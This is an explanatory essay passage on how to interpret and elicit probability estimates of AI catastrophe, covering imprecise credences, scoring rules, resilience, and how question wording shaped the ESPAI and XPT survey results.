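The best-known example in support of Ruth's view comes from an opponent of it. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no obvious symmetries, so 18%, 54% and 91% all look arbitrary. Other philosophers have treated serious questions the same way, including whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American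 city this century. John Maynard Keynes wrote of prices and inventions decades ahead that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". An AI catastrophe by 2056 is at least as hard a case. Levi and Joyce don't think a bigger brain or a faster computer would help, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

Joyce's argument uses two coins. You have seen one land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about the other's bias. A single probability would be 50% for both, although you have far more evidence about the tested coin. Sets of probabilities can represent the difference, with exactly 50% for the tested coin and 0 to 100% for the unknown one.

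Defenders of single numbers reply that the two credences differ in resilience, meaning how little each would be expected to move with more evidence or thought. If you start out regarding every possible bias as equally likely, one toss that lands heads raises your credence in heads on the next toss from 50% to 67% for the unknown coin, but only to about 50.5% for the tested coin. This is a good reply about belief, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin.

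Daniel Ellsberg made that preference famous with an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than blue and the second implies the reverse. Somebody with Ruth's kind of belief can make both choices consistently by being cautious about unknown odds. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein instead argue that people have learned to distrust bets with hidden odds because, in real life, the person offering a bet often has an advantage. The urn choices are therefore good evidence that people dislike unknown odds, but they give only weak support to the idea that this dislike is justified.

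Conflicting evidence can also produce a range. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, you may have plenty of evidence and still no good single figure. So a wide range doesn't always mean the forecaster knows little.

The most awkward objection for Ruth is that the ends of her range are as exact as the number she refuses to give. If the evidence can't support 15% over 16%, it is hard to see how it could support stopping at 20% rather than 21%. The encyclopedia's answer is that every model of belief simplifies, and a set of probabilities is detailed enough for most purposes. Carr (2019) argues instead for a precise credence combined with uncertainty about what to believe, which is meant to do everything that imprecision does. Ruth would then hold the same kind of belief as Owen. The dispute is about whether a person with very little evidence has any basis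 for the weights that Owen uses.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that Ruth's attitude leads to bad decisions. Suppose that somebody offers her the two trades from the table one after the other, and she may accept both. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, and her opinion about AI stays the same throughout. If she buys at 14 cents and sells at 16, she makes 2 cents whether or not the catastrophe happens. (Elga's version uses larger bets on rain, which together guarantee $5.)

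Everyone with a single credence takes at least one of the offers, because anyone above 14% wants to buy and anyone below 16% wants to sell. Ruth's committee disagrees about each offer when it is considered separately, so under E-admissibility or maximality she may turn down both and miss a guaranteed profit. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have sharp credences.

Levi had already accepted that consequence, seeing no obligation to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet, and answered that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits he has no further argument against this position, and asks readers to imagine someone who cares only about money, knows the whole offer in advance and still turns it down.

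Ruth could avoid the problem by pricing every bet at the midpoint of her range, but if her evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 15%, it is also too thin to justify a fair price of exactly 15 cents. Sarah Moss showed that midpoints can also be inconsistent with each other, and Elga accepted this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose a committee has three members. The first gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone and no chance of taking over while leaving people alive, the second gives the reverse, and the third gives neither outcome any chance. The range is 0 to 10% for each outcome and also for "one or the other", so all three midpoints are 5%. But the probability of one or the other should be the sum of the first two, or 10%.

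Maximin expected utility works better if Ruth thinks ahead. If she buys at 14 cents, she will then want to sell at 16, because selling locks in a gain of 2 cents, while keeping the ticket risks an expected loss of 4. If she doesn't buy, she won't sell either, and will end up with nothing. She therefore buys and then sells, since 2 cents is better than nothing. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made this point, and Elga conceded it in the errata. Chandler also replied, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga had not ruled out every rule for imprecise credences. But maximin has a drawback, since it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

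Elga's argument therefore shows that every known way of acting on imprecise credences has some unattractive result, but it doesn't prove that such credences are irrational. The dispute matters outside philosophy because very wide credences can make it impossible to say whether an action does more good than harm. In July 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used Elga's paper to dismiss an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another.

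### White's coin

Roger White's objection is about learning. In his example, a friend knows whether a statement is true, but you know nothing about it. The friend writes whichever is true, the statement or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin and writes the other on the tails side. The friend then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with the statement showing.

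Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. You now know that the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must match your credence in the statement, which is 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. Philosophers call this widening dilation. White finds it absurd to give up a well-founded credence of 50% because of a toss that seems to tell you nothing. It is also odd to start at 50% if you know in advance that you will move to 0 to 100% whichever side lands face up.

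The usual reply is that the toss is informative. Someone nearly sure the statement was true would take its appearance as strong evidence for heads, and someone nearly sure it was false would take it as strong evidence for tails. Ruth's committee behaves like a group of people with different opinions about the statement, who would all start at 50% for heads and end up disagreeing without any of them having made a mistake.

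The result also looks less strange with a range like Ruth's. Suppose the friend can see the future and the statement is "AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2056". If the coin lands with the statement face up, Ruth's credence in heads becomes 10 to 20%. If it lands with the denial face up, her credence in heads becomes 80 to 90%. This is sensible because the friend probably wrote the denial on the heads side. The range would be the same either way only if the original range were centred on 50%.

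Dilation is still a drawback. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved, roughly, that free information is always worth having for someone with a single credence, but this result doesn't fully carry over to sets of credences.

Ordinary evidence can widen a range too. Suppose Ruth learns something that every member of her committee considers twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each member's odds double. The lower end goes from 1:9 to 2:9 and the upper end from 1:4 to 2:4, so her range moves from 10 to 20% up to about 18 to 33%, which is wider even though she has more evidence. Somebody who starts at 0 to 100% can never narrow the range this way, because doubling the odds leaves 0% and 100% unchanged. That is a strong reason not to treat "anything from 0 to 100%" as the humble answer to a question about AI risk.

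### Why ranges are hard to score

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with scoring rules. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 15% gets a penalty of 0.0225 if there is no catastrophe and 0.7225 if there is. Someone whose credence really is 15% expects an average penalty of 0.1275 from reporting 15% and 0.13 from reporting 10%. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that an honest report always has a better expected score than any other report.

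In 2012 Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no rule which gives each forecast a single numerical score can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. For example, if a tournament organiser gives Ruth's "10 to 20%" the same penalties as 15%, she gains nothing by reporting her range honestly. If the organiser subtracts 0.01 from the range's penalties to reward her honesty, people with a credence of exactly 15% will claim to have a range as well. If the organiser adds 0.01 instead, Ruth does better by saying 15%, whatever happens.

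Other penalties have the same problem. Either some single number does at least as well as the range in both outcomes, or the range does better than some single number that somebody honestly believes. This is particularly awkward for Joyce, who holds both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that they are often imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these views can't both be right.

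Researchers have looked for ways around the result. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) note that the theory for judging precise forecasts is well developed, and ask what a 20 to 30% chance of rain means. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that forecasters can't resolve their indecision alone, so the person who will use the forecast has to tell them how. The user would have to tell Ruth in advance whether they care most about the worst case or about something else.

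No journalist does this, and tournaments usually avoid the problem by asking for single numbers. So a public range for AI catastrophe usually hasn't been tested in a way that rewards an honest width. A forecaster who says "5 to 50%" is harder to prove wrong than one who says "10 to 20%", and faces no penalty for giving a less useful range.

### A number and how firm it is

A forecaster can express uncertainty without giving a range. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) proposes giving the best single estimate and then saying how far it would be likely to move. In one example, a forecaster gives 0.37 and adds that another hour of thinking would probably double or halve it. Owen could say "15%, and I'd expect a week's work to move that by about 5 points".

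Two estimates of 50% can differ in how much further thought or research would change them. The probability that a coin lands heads stays at 50% however long you think about it. You might also start at 50% if asked whether it is before noon in a town you have never heard of, but a few seconds on the internet would take you close to 0% or 100%. Writing "50%" or "roughly 50%" doesn't show which kind of estimate you mean.

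Lewis also defends precise figures against the charge of false precision. If someone rounds a 12% risk of famine to 10%, every later calculation that uses it will be off by a sixth. Research on forecasting tournaments gives this defence some support. Rounding into seven bins made everyone's forecasts measurably less accurate, while rounding to the nearest 10 points measurably hurt only superforecasters. Lewis suspects that other people lose some accuracy too, but too little for the studies to detect. Nobody's accuracy has been measured for AI catastrophe, so these results don't make the difference between 14% and 15% meaningful there. Even so, rounding has few advantages besides brevity and not sounding more expert than one is.

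A statement of resilience must be consistent with the credence it describes. A person's credence today should equal the probability-weighted average of the credences they might have later, because if they expect their credence to rise, they should raise it now. If Owen says that his 15% could halve or double, he can't consider the two equally likely, because the average of 7.5% and 30% is 18.75%. Halving has to be twice as likely as doubling, because two thirds of 7.5% plus one third of 30% is 15%.

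People can also check resilience, which they can't do for a range of probabilities. If Owen spends the week on the question and his estimate moves by 25 points, people will know he was wrong about how firm it was without waiting until 2056.

The proposal suits Owen much better than Ruth. She could report how far the ends of her range might move, but she has no single estimate to give first. Kaplan warned that if someone says 0.8 when forced to name a figure, that hardly shows they had a reason for choosing it. If an interviewer insists on a number from Ruth, the one she gives may be worthless.

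Intelligence agencies have a similar problem with the word "confidence", which their official guidelines tie to a mix of factors, including source quality and gaps in knowledge. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) split it into three parts.

The reliability of available evidence is how far a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. In 2007 the CIA director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a site in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence because he could find no other parts of the programme. Although the probability was high, the evidence was too weak to justify an attack, and Bush decided not to bomb the site.

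The range of reasonable opinion is how widely plausible estimates currently differ. Of the three, this is the closest to what Owen means by "10 to 20%".

Responsiveness to new information is how far the estimate might shift as more comes in, so a more responsive estimate is a less resilient one. It matters most to somebody choosing between acting now and waiting. Suppose Owen's estimate is 15%, with a range of 10 to 20%, and he expects a major safety test next year to move it to either 5% or 40%. To be consistent, he must give the move to 5% a chance of five in seven. Both possible new estimates are outside his current range. A government that could wait a year would find it far more useful to know about the test than to know the range.

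For AI catastrophe, "low confidence" could mean that the estimate rests mostly on prior beliefs, that sensible people disagree, or that next year's evidence could change everything. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, each of these three aspects of confidence affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions, and even novices could tell them apart. So it is reasonable to ask a forecaster about them separately.

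### Questions for a real speaker

An interviewer who can ask the forecaster follow-up questions can usually find out which kind of range it is. Below are the answers to expect for a range of 10 to 20%.

| Question | Uncertain about an estimate, like Owen | Imprecise credence, like Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| May I write down 15%? | Yes, or a different single figure | No, I have no grounds for any one figure |
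| Is the catastrophe likelier than drawing a red marble from an urn with 13 red ones in 100? | Yes | I can't say, and I couldn't with 12 or 17 either |
| Would you buy the ticket at every price below 10 cents and sell at every price above 20? | Yes, and I'd also buy at 12 and sell at 18 | Yes, but I might do neither at prices in between |
| What would move you, and how far? | Evidence that would shift my figure | Evidence that would shift one or both ends |
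| How sure are you that the right figure is in the range? | A percentage, such as 80% | I don't think there is one right figure |

Asking whether someone accepts the midpoint of their range is the quickest test, but its answer is the easiest to misread. People agree to 15% out of politeness, or refuse it because they don't want to see it in a headline. A better test uses an urn. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe changing the mix of marbles until a person has no preference between betting on the event and betting on the urn. Owen's preference switches at 15 red marbles. For Ruth, anywhere from about 10 to 20, adding a red marble doesn't settle which bet she prefers. The test can also be used for extinction if we ask which is likelier, the event or drawing a red marble, without offering a prize.

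You can test whether the ends of a range mean anything by asking about bets at prices outside it. If someone says "10 to 20%" but wouldn't pay 8 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, then 10% isn't the lowest probability they take seriously, unless they just dislike betting. Many ranges would probably fail this test, because people choose round numbers without thinking about what lies beyond them.

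The chance that a range contains the right figure can affect the credence itself. Suppose Owen is only 80% sure that the right figure lies between 10 and 20%. He gives a 10% chance that it is lower, averaging 5%, and a 10% chance that it is higher, averaging 50%. His credence is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% + 0.1 × 50%, or 17.5%. If the high cases averaged 90%, it would be 21.5%, above the top of his range. Anyone who gives an interval like this should explain what "the right figure" means, since no outcome will show what it was. Lewis suggests comparing with something definite, such as what the median superforecaster would say.

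The same questions sometimes apply to single figures. In the forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*, a writer gives a p(doom) of 50%, explaining that every future they can imagine in which AI development continues ends badly, and that the 50% allows for everything they haven't thought of. If this means that the writer's reasoning has a 50% chance of being sound, their overall credence in doom is 50% only if humanity is certain to survive when the reasoning is wrong. If humanity would have only a 50% chance of surviving in that case, the credence is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50%, or 75%.

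### When nobody can ask

Most readers find a range in an article and can't ask the speaker what it means. The speaker's other remarks may help, but they seldom show for certain which kind of range it is. When Geoffrey Hinton calls 1% foolish and 10% not unreasonable, he sounds like Ruth, who rules some numbers out without choosing among the rest. But his description of such estimates as gut feeling would fit Owen equally well. The Samotsvety forecaster who gave 35% but could imagine moving a long way in either direction is much easier to classify, because that is a point estimate with low resilience.

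Without such clues, a reader of "10 to 20%" doesn't know whether the speaker has a single credence, whether it would be the midpoint, or how far the range would move after a week's work or a year's news. This makes no difference for some decisions. Ruth and Owen would both support a precaution that is justified at any risk above 5%. But if it is justified only above 15%, Ruth's support depends on her decision rule and Owen's on his weights, which a reader can't learn from the range alone.

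The safest course is to run any later calculation with both ends of the range. This matters most when extending a forecast to a longer horizon, because uncertainty about a yearly risk changes the result. If a calculation needs a single number, the reader can use 15%, but should record it as "15%, midpoint chosen by the reader" so that nobody later quotes it as the speaker's own estimate.

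## How the question shapes the answer

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% might have said 5% or 25% if the question had been worded differently. Survey organisers can measure this effect by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. The groups should hold the same views on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

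The largest experiment of this kind on AI risk is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still described those results as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have come out since. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still used the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey.

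### Three wordings of one question

Each respondent in 2023 got one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause, and one added a deadline. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which has the same title.

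| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The first two medians are equal, although one question covers a century and the other covers all of time. Perhaps the respondents believe that nearly all the risk falls within a century. On that reading, the means imply that about 89% of it does (14.4 divided by 16.2), which is believable because respondents to the same survey gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2047. Or perhaps they had a general feeling of "about 5%" and the deadline hardly affected their answers.

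The medians can't settle this, because many people answer in round numbers. Somebody who thinks the risk is 6% in total and 5% within a century will probably answer 5% to both questions. The last column, the share of people giving at least 10%, is more sensitive. The deadline lowered that share from 47% to 41%, and chance alone would produce a gap that size less than one time in fifty. So at least some respondents took the deadline into account. Nobody was asked about a ten-year deadline, which would have been a much better test because hardly anyone could defend giving the same answer for ten years as for all time.

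AI Impacts uses the equal medians to conclude only that if the typical researcher sees a 5% risk within 100 years, they must see at least a 5% risk overall. That conclusion is sound, but converting the 5% into a risk per year is much less reliable, because the calculation assumes that respondents had 100 years in mind rather than 50 or 500.

The third wording, which asked about human inability to control AI, produced a median twice as high as the question about AI advances in general, and a mean three percentage points higher. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be the more probable of the two. The 2022 survey, with much smaller groups, had the same pair of medians. Some people may have read the question as a conditional one, about what would happen if humans could not control such systems.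 A simpler explanation is that "inability to control" suggests a cause, and people find an outcome more likely once they can picture how it would happen. A journalist who asks "Could AI escape our control and wipe us out?" should expect higher numbers than one who asks about the risk from AI.

Every respondent also answered a broader question that assumed high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Both the assumption and the vaguer outcome should have made this figure higher than the 16.2% in the table, but having to divide the 100% among four other outcomes as well probably lowered it.

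Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that such machines will be built. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. But the question with the assumption has the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption can't have produced the high numbers. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. More detail would have made the answers easier to interpret but, judging by the third wording, would also have raised them.

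### Dates first or probabilities first

When AI Impacts asked when AI would reach a milestone, it gave half the respondents a list of periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability that AI would get there within each. It gave the other half a list of probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked how many years it would take to reach each. Both formats should produce the same cumulative curve, but for high-level machine intelligence, respondents given periods reached 50% at 34 years, and those given probabilities reached it at 17. Grace and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier surveys. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the 2047 date combines both.

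One possible cause is that having to name a year for 90% nudges people into assuming the event will happen. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead, which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. The format is even worse for catastrophes, because someone whose probability levels off at 16% has no year to give for 50%. Most risk questions therefore fix the date and ask for a probability. People still ask for a year in conversation ("When do you think it gets really dangerous?"), but the answers don't belong on the same curve as answers to fixed-date questions.

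The gap between "every task" and "every occupation" was even larger. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all human jobs better and more cheaply by 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks, although a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. They had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would actually replace people, despite an instruction to consider only what is feasible. This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues make it too when they describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment.

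In 2023, 196 respondents contradicted themselves within a single answer by giving cumulative probabilities that fell over time. AI Impacts treated these answers as errors and deleted them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents spend a minute or two on a question. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to see what people would say after months of work, so from June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The institute gave prizes for persuasive arguments and, on the long-range questions, rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

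Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the medians for AI. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
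| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These forecasters did notice the deadlines. The superforecasters' extinction figure is 300 times higher for 2050 than for 2030. They gave figures for all three dates together, which reminds people that the probability should rise with later dates. Even so, one participant later recalled seeing forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and seeing someone estimate that fewer than 100 people will ever live in the future. A form that rejects impossible answers would easily prevent both mistakes.

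The AI experts' 3% in the XPT is not directly comparable with ESPAI's 5%, because only the ESPAI question includes permanent disempowerment, in which everybody might survive. The gap is therefore not good evidence that careful thought lowers the estimate. The 3% is also uncertain. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval for it of 0.49% to 10%, which is wide because the tournament had few AI experts and they disagreed a great deal.

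The organisers may also have influenced the answers by listing seven earlier estimates in their background material on AI. Four were exactly 5%, and one was Toby Ord's 1 in 10. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had taken 10% as the pessimists' position and did not want to seem even crazier. There was no comparison group without the list, so the strength of the effect is unknown. Anchoring can't have determined every answer, because the superforecasters read the same material and ended up at 0.38%.

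Outside a tournament, nobody controls which numbers people have seen. Anyone who gives a p(doom) in 2026 has probably heard "10%" many times. When Evan Hubinger says more than 10% and Geoffrey Hinton says 10 to 20%, part of the agreement may come from a shared sense of which numbers sound serious but respectable.

### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The largest recorded effect of wording comes from the XPT researchers' separate survey of American college graduates. One group gave its estimates as percentages, and its median for human extinction was 5%. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Its median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two groups' answers about AI in particular also differed by almost six orders of magnitude.

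The second group got both the examples and a new format, so the result doesn't show which mattered, and either could have. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 is a small number, and someone who wants to say "unlikely" may choose it without thinking of it as 1 in 20. The "1 in X" format has no smallest answer, and people who see the lightning example may ask whether extinction is more likely than that.

If AI researchers answer in the same way, ESPAI's 5% could stand for almost any small risk, but AI Impacts doubts that it does. A researcher who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those answers can't all stand for tiny risks. AI Impacts also points out that people who had thought hard about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher answers than people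 who hadn't. If the 5% came from forgetting how unlikely rare events are, further thought should lower the answers.

The second of these arguments is the best. The first would apply to the college graduates too, yet they gave 5% in one format and practically nothing in the other. The third has a selection problem, because people who already consider a risk high are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The experiment doesn't show that the tiny figure is what people truly believe, because comparing AI with lightning may anchor them just as badly as a percentage scale does. The experiment is worth repeating with AI researchers, varying the examples and the format separately.

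An interviewer can check an answer of 5% by asking whether the person means 1 in 20, and whether they think the catastrophe is more likely than rolling a double six with two dice (1 in 36). If the comparison startles them, their answer did not express a credence of 5%.

### Neglecting the deadline

The ESPAI result does not show whether people properly account for the length of time a forecast covers. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a cleaner test in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). The psychologist Barbara Mellers asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

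If the danger to Assad was steady, a 15% risk over three months implies a risk of about 28% over six, because the government has to survive both three-month periods and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. The superforecasters' answer was close to this. The ordinary forecasters started from 40% for three months, so they should have reached 64% for six. Their answers make sense only if they thought a government that lasted three months was almost certain to last three more. It is much more likely that they were answering a vaguer question, such as "Is Assad in trouble?"

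Readers can detect this fault in AI forecasts only by comparing different deadlines. If one group gives a 10% risk of catastrophe within 10 years and a similar group gives 10% within 30, a reader who converts both to yearly rates will conclude that the first group is three times as worried, when the two may be equally worried. When a forecaster gives similar percentages for several deadlines, as Hinton has, the reason might be this fault or a view about the total risk over all time.

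The best precaution is to ask the same person for probabilities for several deadlines at once, as the XPT did. But people who see 2030, 2050 and 2100 in a row know their numbers are supposed to rise, and some will space them out neatly without believing in the spacing.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Ranges that people are 80% sure contain the right answer usually contain it much less than 80% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested a remedy in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). Researchers usually set the confidence level first and ask the expert for limits to match. In the four-step question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and only then says how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. To compare the intervals, the researchers then stretch or shrink them all to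 the same confidence level.

The four-step method was tested in three studies with 79 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or the size of marine invertebrate populations. Once adjusted to 80% confidence, their intervals contained the right answer 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident. However, the two studies that compared the methods suggested that four steps work better than three.

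Owen, from the previous section, gave a range of 10 to 20% for AI catastrophe, with a best guess of 15%. Asked the fourth question, he might say he is only 50% confident in that range. To convert it to a range with 80% confidence, the researchers' method would multiply the distance from his best guess to each end by 1.6, giving 7 to 23%. Without the fourth question, a reader would not know that the range needed widening.

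The experiments support this only by analogy, since no outcome will show whether Owen's range was right. The method is easier to defend for AI questions that get an answer, such as the year AI passes a given test. If a forecaster's intervals for those questions are regularly too narrow, that is a good reason to distrust the width of their range for catastrophe.

### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

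Rounding makes good forecasters somewhat less accurate, as the previous section described, but it does more harm to forecasts with deadlines. Suppose someone's credences are 3% by 2036, 6% by 2046 and 7% by 2056. Rounded to the nearest five, they all become 5%, and the whole danger seems to lie before 2036. Rounding distorts small risks most. AI Impacts accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers in its survey would be better given as tiny fractions of a percent. This doesn't affect the median and hardly changes the mean, but it means those individual answers can't be read as exact.

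Many people answer exactly 50% even when they can write any number. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some of them mean "fifty-fifty" as an expression for having no idea. In a survey on AI extinction, a few such answers can raise the mean considerably. If nine out of ten respondents average 10% and the tenth writes 50% to mean "don't know", the mean is 14%. The median barely changes, which is one reason to prefer it here.

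*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered the first of the ESPAI questions by choosing a range instead of writing a number. Before the event, the median answer was "40–60%" and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers. The paper lists four likely reasons for the difference: people who attend an event on AI risk are more worried than most, the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" development, two years had passed, and the audience chose from ranges. A middle range is an easy choice for people with no opinion, but without a "don't know" option, this comparison can't show how many chose it for that reason.

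Comparing one forecaster's answers for different deadlines can also show whether a number is a real estimate. Someone who gives 50% for the next ten years and also 50% for the next hundred probably means "don't know", unless they can explain why the danger would end after ten years.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

If a change of format can move an answer by a factor of 750,000, governments might do better to ignore such numbers, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research or for private decisions.

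They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but nothing in the past resembles AI extinction closely enough. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because physics connects the many small impacts they have observed with the rare large ones, but AI has no such theory. The third way is judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at close to zero. Shendruk makes the same complaint more bluntly, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adding that averaging hunches only produces another hunch.

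A good record could in principle justify trusting a forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records can't be used to assess skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities across the whole range, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score.

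That number depends heavily on the set-up. When both forecasters answer the same questions, luck largely cancels out, and a rough calculation reduces the trillion questions to about a hundred thousand. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. Someone who built a tournament around small risks could therefore detect forecasters who exaggerate them. But such a tournament can't show that skill at forecasting rare floods and bank failures carries over to AI, so the objection still holds on that point.

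They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The XPT gives this some support, since 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. AI Impacts replies that its invitations never mentioned risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that a few people already worried about extinction produced the result, though 85% of the people invited didn't respond, and their views are unknown.

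Another of their arguments is weaker. They argue that an unsure forecaster does best to report the top of their range, because under some scoring rules the penalty for saying 0% to something that then happens is unlimited. But under those rules, Owen's best report is his actual credence, 15%. Ruth, who has no single credence, should report the top of her range, 20%, if she wants to limit her worst expected penalty.

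AI Impacts agrees that its numbers are rough and thinks they should prompt more analysis, not be acted on as if they were precise. It defends collecting them for two reasons. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that some do, whether or not they are right. Second, governments have to guess anyway. A government that lets companies proceed because the risk is unproven is betting that the risk is small, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than one official's unspoken guess.

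The second reason is a good argument against treating an unreliable probability as zero, but it doesn't justify using the 5% in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a death rate. Whether the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Across the four ESPAI questions, the mean ranged from 9% to 19%, which makes no difference to a precaution worth taking at 1%. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters, 3% against 0.38%, would change that decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be terrible. This approach avoids the need for an exact number, but deciding how much to spend on each scenario still requires probabilities.

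Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, has made a different defence, arguing that written probabilities give people a starting point for saying where they disagree and why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute tried this with 22 people who held opposing views about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that there is too little evidence to change anyone's mind. But the organisers also asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. The worried group put the chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

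## Turning a probability with a deadline into a yearly rate

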